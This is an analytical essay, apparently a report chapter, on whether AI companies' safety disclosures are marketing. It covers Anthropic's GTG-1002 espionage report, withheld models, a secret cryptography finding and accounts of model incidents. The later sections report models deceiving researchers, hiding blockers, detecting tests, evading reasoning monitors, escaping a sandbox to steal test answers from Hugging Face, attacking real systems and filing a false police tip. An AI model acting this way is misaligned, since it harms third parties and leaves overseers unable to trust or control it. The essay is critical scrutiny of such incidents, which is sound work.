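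The report's closing passage gives some support to critics who call it advertising. Anthropic asks why it should keep releasing models that people can misuse like this, and answers that the same abilities make Claude "crucial for cyber defense". It mentions that its own investigators relied on Claude and advises security teams to experiment with AI. The advice may be good, but it also promotes Anthropic's product.

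Sceptics had reason to be wary of Anthropic's claims about hacking. The Stack noted that in 2024 Jason Clinton, then the company's security chief, said a Claude model could find complex software flaws with "trivial prompting". The researcher Sean Heelan examined the example and found that the model had apparently invented both the flaw and the fix.

The most spirited defence came from Forrester, a firm that advises businesses on technology. Its *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem* concedes that "It is marketing" and warns readers not to forget it. But Forrester argued that security professionals had complained for years about companies hiding their breaches and were now sneering at companies that published. It added that security firms themselves usually admitted a breach only when forced to. Only the AI companies could see how attackers used their models, it said,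 so defenders who dismissed their reports as hype would miss evidence they couldn't get elsewhere.

Forrester is right that mockery can teach companies to keep quiet, and even a vague report gives a security chief something to show the board when asking for money. It was less convincing when it suggested that people were unfairly holding AI companies to the standards of top security vendors. OpenAI isn't a security vendor either, and a month earlier it had matched the behaviour in its own threat report to the industry's standard catalogue of attack techniques. Anthropic had also claimed a historic first, and people who do that can expect questions. (Forrester had something to sell too: the article recommends its own framework for AI security.)

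Anthropic admitted that its safeguards had failed and that its product had helped to rob several organisations. Jones credits it with publishing what other companies often try to conceal, but also observes that none of its earlier disclosures had ruined its reputation, and that they had if anything improved it. The admission was therefore less damaging than it looked, and doesn't do much to show that Anthropic is unusually careful. It does make outright invention improbable, because a company that only wanted publicity could have found a safer way to get it than admitting a failure, telling the authorities and the victims, and then sending an executive to repeat the story under oath.

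Yann LeCun made the accusation of regulatory capture mentioned earlier after Senator Chris Murphy responded to this report by calling for tougher regulation of AI. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Murphy that he was "being played" and that Anthropic was scaring people with "dubious studies" to get open-source models "regulated out of existence". The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* notes that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, had made a similar charge. LeCun had a conflict of interest, since Meta had built its AI strategy around models that anyone could download.

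Anthropic's requests to Congress are a better guide to its aims than either side's suspicions. Graham wanted government testing of models before release, better channels for sharing threat intelligence, and AI tools for defenders. He also supported "light-touch" transparency rules for the largest developers and limits on China's access to advanced chips. None of these measures would outlaw open models, but the chip controls would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. The spying case was an awkward argument for those controls, because GTG-1002 had used an American model running on American computers. Graham argued that attacks using a powerful Chinese model would be harder to detect, which may well be true but does not apply to this case.

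### Did anybody else see it?

Most of the security industry uses ATT&CK, a catalogue of hacking techniques maintained by the American nonprofit MITRE. ATT&CK now has an entry for the case, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, which readers could easily mistake for independent confirmation.

MITRE's entry on the campaign relies on Anthropic's own account. The downloadable version, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)*, describes the hackers' techniques one by one, citing only Anthropic's report for each. Glexia's *C0062*, a security company's copy of the page, shows the full reference list, which contains only MITRE's own record, Anthropic's report and Anthropic's blog post. MITRE was more cautious about who was responsible, writing that the group had a "likely China nexus", while Anthropic was confident that the Chinese state was behind it.

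The entry is still useful because it puts Anthropic's account into standard terms that defenders can compare with their own alerts, which is one of the things djnn had found missing. But it can't be used to check whether the account is true.

The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) also relied on Anthropic for the facts. Its letter inviting the company to testify introduced them with the words "According to Anthropic's November 2025 report". VentureBeat's count of four victims presumably came from Klein. The authorities and the private recipients of the indicators may know more, but none of these accounts draws on information from them. Bell had suggested in SC Media that corroboration could come from a victim's statement, a government's confirmation, or indicators that independent researchers could analyse. A year later, the public case for GTG-1002 still depends on Anthropic's own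 account.

### What changed in September 2026

Anthropic's next threat report, published ten months later, is far longer and includes much of what the critics had asked for, whether or not their complaints caused the changes.

| | November 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | One campaign | Many cases in seven areas of harm |
| Indicators of compromise | None in public | Published for at least four hacking cases |
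| Tools and malware | General types only | Many by name |
| Outside reporting | Links only to Anthropic's own pages | Refers to Microsoft's research and other public reporting |
| AI's share of the work | 80 to 90%, with no stated measure | "Nearly all" in one case, with no stated measure |
| How typical the cases are | Probably reflects "consistent patterns" across leading models | "Aren't typical misuse" |

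The links to outside reporting are probably the biggest improvement. One case concerns GTG-20006, a Russian espionage group that targeted Ukrainian officials and drone makers. It also tampered with hotel Wi-Fi systems to infect guests' devices. Anthropic notes that Microsoft described the same method in July 2026 under the name CaptiveCrunch, and says its own attribution fits public reporting about Midnight Blizzard, a well-known Russian state group. A sceptic can now compare two companies' accounts. Microsoft's research is stronger evidence that the hotel attacks happened than it is for Anthropic's claims about how much of the work AI did, which only Anthropic could observe.

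The attributions are also more specific. GTG-10007 was a Chinese-speaking group that Anthropic placed in Changsha. Two of its members were undergraduates, and one was interviewing for a hacking job at a Chinese security company. Anthropic calls their work espionage but doesn't say that the state employed them. It also reports that the group scanned governments around the world, but that its hands-on break-ins were all at victims inside China. A publicist would have left that out, because it complicates the story of Chinese spies attacking the West. But the account of this group includes no list of indicators, so the only Chinese espionage case among the main hacking studies is as hard to check as GTG-1002.

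Some of the new material is unflattering. One criminal used a stolen access key to run attacks through Claude for about three weeks, and a political hacker ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. Anthropic stresses that the thieves took the keys from its customers and never breached its own systems. It also stresses that it found no malicious hacking on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, and credits their safeguards. That will reassure buyers, but Anthropic may have missed some misuse.

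The press coverage was not obviously good advertising. Basu's Axios article, *Anthropic report* (2026), described five ways people had exploited Claude for "war, spying and repression". OpenAI had received a much more flattering headline, about ChatGPT refusing to help.

Anthropic's statement that the cases "aren't typical misuse" is a small but valuable concession, because in 2025 it had invited readers to generalise from a single campaign. In 2026 it said that it had picked the "most notable and novel" activity it had seen, but not how many cases it had picked from. For most of the hacking cases, Anthropic also doesn't say how long the group had been using Claude before it was detected, or what led to the detection. Anthropic writes that it "disrupted" the activity every time, but in several cases the hackers had already stolen large amounts of data, including more than 300,000 identity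 records from one North African government body.

### Is copying Claude a safety threat?

The seventh area of harm is distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to give it similar abilities at a fraction of the cost. It differs from the other six because Anthropic is the first victim when somebody copies Claude without permission. The victims in the other six are mostly people outside the company, such as officials, dissidents, or lonely users of fake dating apps.

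There is a safety argument for including distillation in the report. A distilled copy may lack the original's safeguards, and if people can download it, nobody can close a dangerous user's account. Distillation was also the only kind of misuse in the report that involved the company's most powerful models. But the commercial interest is just as clear, since a cheap imitation of Claude takes customers from Claude. Putting the complaint in a threat report beside more serious cases makes it seem somewhat more serious too. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude misuse report*, summarised the contents as "spying, weapons software and distillation cases", as if these were all the same sort of thing. Anthropic could answer the objection by reporting separately what the copying cost it and what danger, if any, the copies posed to others.

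### Did the warning come true?

In 2025 Anthropic predicted that GTG-1002's methods would spread and that less skilled groups would soon be able to carry out large attacks. Ten months later it said that the "operating model has now proliferated across every class of actors we investigated". One example was the political hacker with the stolen keys, who apparently worked alone and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions.

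Anthropic had predicted attacks like this one, so its report that one had happened needs checking. The closest thing to a statistic comes from Guru and colleagues, who found that among the 832 banned accounts mentioned earlier, the share Anthropic scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Anthropic devised the score itself, and the researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Accounts with too little detail to study were left out, and they may differ from these 832. Only 54 of the 832 used Claude to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network, as GTG-1002 had done. So as late as March 2026, most of these hackers were still using AI to prepare attacks rather than run them.

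The warning was broadly right about where hacking was going, and some of the evidence comes from outside Anthropic. Software that does much the same job as GTG-1002's framework, such as PentAGI, is now free to download, so the hardest part of the original operation has become much easier. Google found that criminals had probably used an AI model, not one of Google's own, to find and exploit a previously unknown flaw. Models have also improved, and by June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws at a level approaching that of the best human researchers. Tentler's doubt that models could do such things now looks mistaken.

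Beaumont's objections have lasted better, because they were about the evidence, and nothing published since has made the GTG-1002 story easier to verify. But he may have taken too much comfort in the fact that defenders could already detect the hackers' off-the-shelf tools. According to Anthropic, the Russian group in the 2026 report used AI agents to check whether security products recognised its malware and to rebuild it until it went undetected. Anthropic published indicators for that case, so other companies can look for the malware themselves.

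## Is holding back a model on safety grounds a form of marketing?

Security staff can search their networks for the Russian group's malware, but they have nothing to search for when a company announces that it is withholding a dangerous model. We can still ask whether the danger was real, whether withholding the model reduced harm, and whether the company profited.

### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI made the first famous announcement that it was holding back a model on safety grounds. The model, GPT-2, could continue almost any passage of text, and OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. The company published a version less than a tenth of the full size, then larger ones in May and August. In November it released the full model and reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

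Critics called this a stunt. Anima Anandkumar, who then led machine-learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping its work and spreading fear while making it harder for other scientists to reproduce the results. The restriction was also easy to get around. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, released their own copy of the full-size model, which cost about $50,000 in computing to train.

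GPT-2 wasn't very dangerous, since its text tended to become incoherent after a few paragraphs. But OpenAI correctly guessed how people would misuse better models, as its own threat reports now show. Nobody can tell whether the staged release prevented any harm, because if few criminals wanted GPT-2, OpenAI would have seen little misuse even without it.

OpenAI began to make money from withholding models in 2020, when it kept its next model, GPT-3, on its own computers and sold access to it. It argued, reasonably, that this let it cut off abusers and that the income would pay for research. But because withholding a model was now also profitable, outsiders could no longer treat it as much of a sign of caution. Dario Amodei, who had worked on GPT-2, left soon afterwards and co-founded Anthropic.

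### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, saying it was too good at hacking. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything comparable.

Sam Altman, who accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing", was not a neutral judge, since his company, OpenAI, competes with Anthropic for customers. OpenAI soon did much the same as Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI said in August it "cannot rule out" that its next model had "critical" hacking abilities. OpenAI launched that model, GPT-6 Astra, in September, but reserved the most powerful of those abilities for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6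 Astra debuts* (2026).

Altman could fairly reply that Astra was more dangerous than Mythos Preview had been. That would mean Anthropic had acted too early, a much milder accusation than that it frightened people to sell a product.

In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI, an outside research group, reviewed the public evidence on whether the danger was real. It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. For example, an attacker might find that a program mishandles oversized files, then exploit the flaw by building a file that takes over the computer.

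Anthropic kept the model from the public mainly because of what an attacker could do with it, and Epoch's review supports that decision. It gave the model to defenders so that they could find their own flaws first, but the evidence that the model is much better at finding flaws is thinner. Defenders still benefit from a model that can exploit flaws, because a working attack shows them which of many minor bugs they need to fix immediately.

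The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, also examined Mythos Preview. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small simulation of a company's computer network. The network was weakly defended, so this doesn't show that the model could have broken into a well-run bank. But the two checks together make it very unlikely that Anthropic invented the danger.

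The harm the restriction prevented is much harder to estimate. We would need to know how many flaws the Glasswing organisations repaired that attackers would otherwise have exploited. A count of repairs would exaggerate the benefit, because attackers never use most software flaws. The benefit was also bound to be temporary. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, defenders had only months to prepare.

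Anthropic gave up some sales by refusing most customers, which costs more than issuing a press release. The loss may have been fairly small, though, because computing power was scarce and the company might have struggled to serve everyone anyway. Anthropic also got a lot of attention for the model, even though very few customers could buy it.

### Fable, two months later

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with added safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. In Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, the business analyst Ben Thompson sympathised with cynics who saw the April warning as scaremongering, given how soon Fable followed it. But he found Fable extremely impressive and accepted that a cautious release could have been justified.

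Somebody apparently found a way around the safeguards soon after the launch. The US government then ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic complied by shutting down Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for all customers. Anthropic objected that the bypass had exposed only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without one. It has since been able to put Fable back on sale.

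Thompson asked why a company would release a model it thought so dangerous, and then fight a government that was doing what the company claimed to want. Anthropic's position was more coherent than his question implies, because the powerful model it withheld in April was a different product from the version with safeguards it sold in June. But this argument depends on the safeguards working, and Anthropic said that some narrow bypasses were inevitable.

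Thompson's larger point was that Anthropic's safety measures keep suiting its business. With Fable, the company began storing all users' data for 30 days, even for business customers whose data it had promised not to keep. It said it needed the data to catch people bypassing the safeguards and wouldn't train models on it, but Thompson suspects that it eventually will. Anthropic had also planned to secretly make Fable worse at helping people build advanced AI models, which would have affected an estimated 0.03% of traffic. It soon dropped the secrecy and now sends such requests to a weaker model.

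In Thompson's view, Anthropic's staff sincerely believe that they alone take the danger seriously enough, and this belief lets them justify one self-serving decision after another. He compares the company to Apple, which has always said that such decisions were good for its users, and has often been right.

If he is correct, we won't learn much by asking whether Anthropic is sincere, because sincere and cynical managers would often make the same choice. Decisions where safety and profit conflict are more revealing. Anthropic's record in those months was mixed. In April it delayed selling its best model, and in June it resisted an order to stop selling a model, though it may have been right that the government's evidence was weak.

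### The Astra that OpenAI held back

OpenAI faced a similar conflict over GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, and announced on 28 September that it was delaying the model. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at completing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. The company was worried more about the model acting on its own than about criminals misusing it.

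Newspaper accounts were harsher than OpenAI's. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cited a similar account in the *New York Times*. Both articles described the release as cancelled, whereas OpenAI called it delayed. In the end, OpenAI released two smaller models in the same series, GPT-6.1 Sol and Terra. Its next Astra model was GPT-6.2, which came out seven weeks after the announcement.

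As reported, Jain's explanation was general and included no test scores, so outsiders couldn't judge how far the model had fallen short. It was still believable because the story was about as unflattering as Anthropic's admission about GTG-1002, and because OpenAI had recently admitted that its agents had used US government websites in unexpected ways.

Delaying the release protected customers, but a model that exceeds its instructions can also do so inside the company testing it, so OpenAI's decisions about training mattered at least as much. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) records that OpenAI paused some training shortly before the delay. It had also paused some earlier in the summer, after its system hacked another AI company, and that time it gave details. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI wrote that it had stopped certain training for two weeks while it isolated its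 systems better and expanded its monitoring, and that it restarted a large training run on 28 August. An employee or an inspector could contradict these dates and measures if they were false, so they are better evidence than a promise about high standards.

OpenAI had commercial reasons to look careful. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes both companies as preparing potentially record-breaking share offerings while trying to assure governments that their models were safe. OpenAI also announced the delay a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. The delay set OpenAI back somewhat, because it had reportedly planned to launch the new model in October. But it still had a new flagship to sell, GPT-6 Astra, which was less than four weeks old.

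The best way to judge the delay is by what had improved when GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra, and scored about the same on most of its other alignment tests. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to its coding tool that substantially reduced these omissions. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the models, has a section on the problem, which it calls "blocker deception".

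Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes other unwelcome findings from the same document. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when OpenAI was testing it, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model can detect the test.

OpenAI therefore seems to have made more progress on unauthorised actions than on deception. But its main comparison was with GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. Outsiders would need the same tests run on GPT-6.1 Astra, the model that had failed to meet the bar, to see what the seven weeks had achieved. Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* that some early users found the new models declaring tasks finished too soon. That could be a side effect of making a very persistent model less persistent, though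 nobody has shown that it is. OpenAI thought some reviewers had missed its last-minute improvements.

Outside evidence is stronger for the hacking risk that slowed GPT-6 Astra in August. In December, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both models had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, the institute concluded that the result supported OpenAI's "critical" rating.

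### A discovery that nobody will describe

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI said that researchers testing unreleased models at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies announced that they were holding back the details. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) doesn't name the algorithms, explain the methods or give exact dates. The companies wrote that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand future quantum computers.

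Anthropic had been much more open in July, when *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how the company's researchers had used Mythos Preview to find an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that such an attack is extremely easy to verify, because its discoverers can hand over the code and anyone can check that it recovers secret keys. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to the website PostQuantum.com. But nobody was relying on HAWK yet, whereas publishing an attack on encryption that banks use would help thieves as well as letting sceptics check the claim.

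The December claim has government confirmation, which the GTG-1002 story still lacks. On 2 December, American agencies warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting encryption now in use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes what Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists about the threat the next day: "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". Two days later, Anthropic and OpenAI published their statement and said the American warning had referred to their findings.

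This kind of confirmation can partly replace public detail because most people couldn't check the detail anyway and would rely on specialists who had read the paper. Green notes that with attacks subtler than the one on HAWK, experts often have to check that the proof proves the right thing, even when a computer has verified it. A private check by competent people can give some of the same assurance, especially when they have seen the evidence and have something to lose if they are wrong. Whitehouse's agency has the expertise, since it belongs to GCHQ, Britain's codebreaking service. It also has no AI model to sell, and it would look foolish if the discovery turned out to be wrong.

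Hundreds of researchers would look for mistakes in a published attack, but the public has only a few officials' word for this one. Whitehouse had learned of the discovery from the agency's American partner through classified channels, and Martin's report doesn't make clear whether British mathematicians checked the work themselves. The agency also had its own use for the news, because it wants organisations to adopt post-quantum encryption by set deadlines. Whitehouse cited the discovery as a reason to stop treating those deadlines as optional.

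The confirmation also leaves out how serious the problem is. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the US government have explained whether the flaws merely weaken some mathematical assumptions or break the encryption completely. The official reassurance is not fully independent either, because the NSA, America's codebreaking agency, and two other US bodies concluded that there was no "immediate and widespread threat" in consultation with the AI companies.

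Whitehouse also declined to say who had made the discovery. The American agencies credited AI companies, but did not explain how much of the work the models did and how much the researchers did. Officials have therefore confirmed what matters most to defenders, but have said much less about the models' contribution, which is the information that would help companies sell them.

Secrecy can also do harm. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, understands that the experts who know the details are sworn to silence, so everyone else has to guess. He fears that frightened organisations will rush to replace their encryption and knock out important systems. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, made one of the better guesses. He inferred from the algorithms singled out in the NSA's guidance that the discovery may be a way to attack common 256-bit elliptic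 curves with ordinary computers. If he is right, hostile governments can make the same inference, and the secrecy protects the method of attack better than it hides which algorithms are vulnerable.

Anthropic and OpenAI gained from the announcement, because governments had vouched for a discovery that made their unreleased models look formidable. They also used it to argue against slowing such research, on the grounds that American labs aren't the only ones doing it. But they committed to moving their own systems to post-quantum encryption by the first half of 2027 instead of several years later, which will cost them money. Outsiders will be able to check part of this, since anyone who connects to a company's website can see what kind of encryption it uses.

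## What have the announcements left out?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they will change their encryption, so anyone will be able to check whether they do. Facts that a company never mentions are much harder to check, and every safety announcement leaves some out.

A missing fact is an omission, whatever the reason for it. The company may not know it, the law may forbid publication, or nobody may have thought it interesting. Concealment is worse, because the company knows the fact and deliberately keeps it from people who would want it. Some critics go further and accuse companies of using good news about safety to obscure bad news. To prove that, they would have to show that:

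- the company knew the fact;
- it withheld the fact;
- its publicity drew attention away from the fact.

The third condition is usually the hardest to establish. If a company publishes a threat report in the same month that it keeps quiet about an accident, the two decisions may have come from departments that don't talk to each other. An internal document explaining the purpose of the publicity would be much better evidence than the timing, and so would a public statement that encouraged people to stop looking.

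### Totals that nobody publishes

Announcements most often leave out the denominator, the total against which reported successes should be judged. Companies publish what they caught, which depends partly on how hard they looked. Suppose that misuse of a chatbot falls from 1,000 campaigns a year to 800, while the company hires more investigators and raises the share it catches from 10% to 40%. Its bans rise from 100 to 320. A newspaper might report that misuse had tripled, although it had fallen by a fifth.

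Reports of child sexual abuse material show how much such counts can change. OpenAI sent 947 reports to America's National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2024, and 75,027 in the first half of 2025. Abuse of its products almost certainly didn't grow 79-fold in a year. OpenAI had expanded its capacity to review material, and had also gained users and added new ways to upload images.

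A company could estimate how much misuse it misses by having people check a random sample of conversations. Facebook has published estimates of this kind for hate speech since 2020. The method works less well for rare harms. If one conversation in a million belongs to a hacking campaign, a sample of 100,000 will probably contain none. Checking that sample would also require strangers to read 100,000 private conversations, nearly all of them innocent.

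Total misuse therefore doesn't meet the first condition, because the companies don't know it either. But a company does know how many accounts it banned, how many investigators it employed and how many cases began with an outside tip. Publishing those figures together would make a rise in bans much easier to interpret.

Insurers have a practical reason to want better numbers. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) describe the risk from the most advanced AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) as "largely unpriced and invisible". They propose a shared database of incidents and compare growth in incidents with growth in usage. An insurer might accept a doubling of accidents if usage grew tenfold.

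### What companies told their investors

Researchers can partly make up for the missing totals by starting with harm that is already public and checking whether the company had mentioned it. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) did this with warnings to investors. Companies registered with America's Securities and Exchange Commission must describe the important risks to their business in regular filings, and may be liable if they mislead investors.

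The researchers gathered 9,001 incidents in which AI had caused harm, from three public databases, and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. They used two AI models to sort the incidents and the warnings in the filings into the same 24 types of risk, and a person checked samples. For 1,901 of the incidents, the company involved had filed both before and after, so the researchers could see whether it had warned investors about that type of risk.

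In half of the 1,901 cases, the company didn't mention the type of risk before the incident or in its next filing. Companies covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. They reported just 33 of the incidents themselves, or 1.7%. But the share of incidents without a matching warning fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

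The researchers looked only at filings for investors, so a company that apologised for an accident at length on its blog could still count as silent. Their finding therefore doesn't show that AI companies admit fewer than 2% of their accidents. OpenAI isn't in the sample because it doesn't file with the commission, although the databases link it to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet, Google's owner. The databases also rely on news coverage, so they miss accidents that nobody noticed.

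On the other hand, the matching favoured companies, because a vague sentence about AI making mistakes could count as a warning. Allmendinger and colleagues cite Meta, which added AI agents to its list of risks without acknowledging that the risk had already materialised. An investor reading that would reasonably think the problem was hypothetical. The study shows a lot of omission and a little that looks like concealment, but it didn't test whether publicity distracted anyone.

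### The banned account in Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people, most of them at a school, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier, after its systems flagged conversations about gun violence. Some employees wanted to warn the Canadian police, but OpenAI decided against it on the grounds that it saw no credible and imminent plan to hurt anyone.

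OpenAI contacted the police after the attack, but the public first learned of the ban from the *Wall Street Journal*. The company later discovered that the attacker had opened a second account, which again shows how weak a ban is on its own. Sam Altman apologised to the town in April, and OpenAI lowered its threshold for reporting users.

The first two conditions hold here, with a qualification. OpenAI knew about the account and told neither the police nor the public, but in June 2025 it knew only that somebody had written disturbing things, as many people do who never hurt anyone. The third condition doesn't hold. OpenAI published a threat report that October, but nothing suggests it did so to distract people from a danger it had judged too slight to report.

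The case shows a flaw in counting bans as successes. Until February, it would have looked like any other foiled threat, in which the company found a user breaking its rules and closed the account.

OpenAI has also referred a Florida man to the FBI, but one referral and one failure to refer aren't enough to show how often it judges correctly. We would need to know how many users its staff considered reporting, how many they reported, and what became of those they did and didn't report. A company can publicise a referral that turned out well, but the public usually doesn't learn of a decision not to report unless somebody gets hurt.

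### Reading private chats

An AI company can't report a dangerous user without looking at what its users type. OpenAI said in August 2025 that when its systems detect a user planning to harm others, they send the conversation to a small team of human reviewers. The reviewers can ban the user, and may tell the police if they see an imminent threat of serious physical harm.

Many people object to this because they tell chatbots things they would hesitate to tell a friend. Altman himself has argued that conversations with an AI deserve something like the legal protection that conversations with a doctor or lawyer have.

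Detection also produces false alarms. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot and 100 of them are planning an attack. A detector that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags only one innocent user in 10,000 will still flag about 10,000 innocent people, so fewer than one in a hundred of its warnings will be right. Human reviewers can clear most of the innocent users, but only by reading their conversations, and a mistake could send armed police to an innocent person's home. If a company lowers its threshold for reporting users after a tragedy, it will probably catch more attackers but also report more people who were only writing a violent story.

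Defenders of monitoring can reply that therapists in many places must also break confidentiality to prevent serious violence. That is a good argument for some duty to warn. But a therapist knows the patient, and doesn't search everybody else's sessions for signs of danger.

Companies seldom draw attention to this cost when they describe a foiled threat. OpenAI did not say how it came to read the plans for the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, but this omission is hardly concealment, because the company says publicly that it monitors conversations.

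### The companies' own accidents

In July 2026 AI companies began admitting that their models had broken into other people's computers, mostly during training or testing. Willison (2026), a software developer, has kept a dated log of these incidents on his blog. For some of the incidents, the table shows who told the public first.

| Incident | Who told the public first | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
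| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face | 16 July |
| Claude breaks into three organisations | Anthropic | 30 July |
| An OpenAI model breaks into a website during an outside firm's test | OpenAI | 5 August |
| Meta's Muse Spark breaks into a company | Journalists | 5 August |
| OpenAI's agents take over a German wiki | Outside researchers | 4 September |
| Google's Gemini breaks into three companies | Google, after a journalist's inquiry | 18 September |
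| Claude sends a false tip to Philadelphia police | The police | 9 October |

During a hacking test, OpenAI's agents escaped from their closed environment through a previously unknown software flaw. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, to look for the test's answers. OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in. Five days is a short time to investigate, so the delay isn't evidence of concealment. OpenAI later described the events in detail at a security conference, but it deserves less credit than if it had disclosed the break-in before Hugging Face did. Although the story was embarrassing for OpenAI, one commentator asked in a headline whether it was "a very bad marketing stunt".

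Anthropic deserves more credit for its July disclosure. After the Hugging Face case, it reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had attacked real systems. In the most worrying incident, Claude uploaded malicious software to a public library of code, and 15 real systems ran it. At least one of the organisations Claude broke into hadn't noticed, so Anthropic might not have been found out if it had said nothing. It also published the total number of runs, which shows that about one in 23,500 involved such an attack.

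That figure was too low, because Anthropic had missed a fourth incident, which it disclosed on 9 September. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Missed Fourth Claude Network Breakout* reports that Anthropic also agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigate. METR would see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees could share confidential information with it.

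The July disclosure included some reassurance for customers. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic said that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour. Saying so benefited the company, but the disclosure also contained unflattering facts.

### One mistake, four announcements

Irregular, a security firm, was testing models for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. It mistakenly left some test environments connected to the internet, and the models attacked real systems that they had been told were simulated. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular informed the companies in late July.

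Google then said nothing in public until the *Wall Street Journal* contacted it in September. Google argued that the break-ins hadn't warranted disclosure, because Gemini had done no harm and had stopped each time it identified the company as real. That is a reason to think the incidents were minor, but Gemini had guessed passwords until it got into one of the systems, and the owners might not have considered that harmless.

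Google therefore knew about the incidents and withheld them. Its regular threat report, released in September, covered other people's misuse of AI. The report doesn't satisfy the third condition, because Google would probably have published it anyway.

Constantin points out that the separate announcements also gave people the wrong idea of what had happened. These incidents largely came from one supplier's badly configured test, but four companies losing control of four models sounds like evidence of how powerful AI has become. Leaving out a shared cause can make models look more formidable than they are, which may sometimes be good for business.

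Irregular was less forthcoming than most of its clients. Martin (2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*) asked the firm in early August whether Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were the only clients affected. A spokesperson said the investigation was continuing and declined to give details. Irregular had already told Google about its incidents.

Later that month Irregular published a post about the accident, *Addressing Recent Incidents*. The company put the rate of incidents at fewer than one in 10,000 "advanced simulations", but didn't say how many simulations it had run. That rate would mean fewer than five incidents in 50,000 simulations, or fewer than 500 in five million. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, found "a lot of marketing spin" in the post. "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader," he said in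 The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*.

Irregular's post said it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", although Google didn't comment until several weeks later. Irregular may have meant "relevant" more narrowly, and a contractor often can't name a client without permission. But a reader would naturally have concluded that there was no other company to ask about. Of all the accidents, this comes closest to meeting the three conditions, because Irregular knew about Google, withheld that information, and published a sentence that discouraged people from looking further.

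The UK AI Security Institute, a public body, was more open about a similar embarrassment. In late July, agents targeted real people and organisations during its tests. Within about a week, the institute had reported 19 cases in 122 attempts and named the models. It had no product to protect, which presumably made it easier to be open.

### The false murder tip

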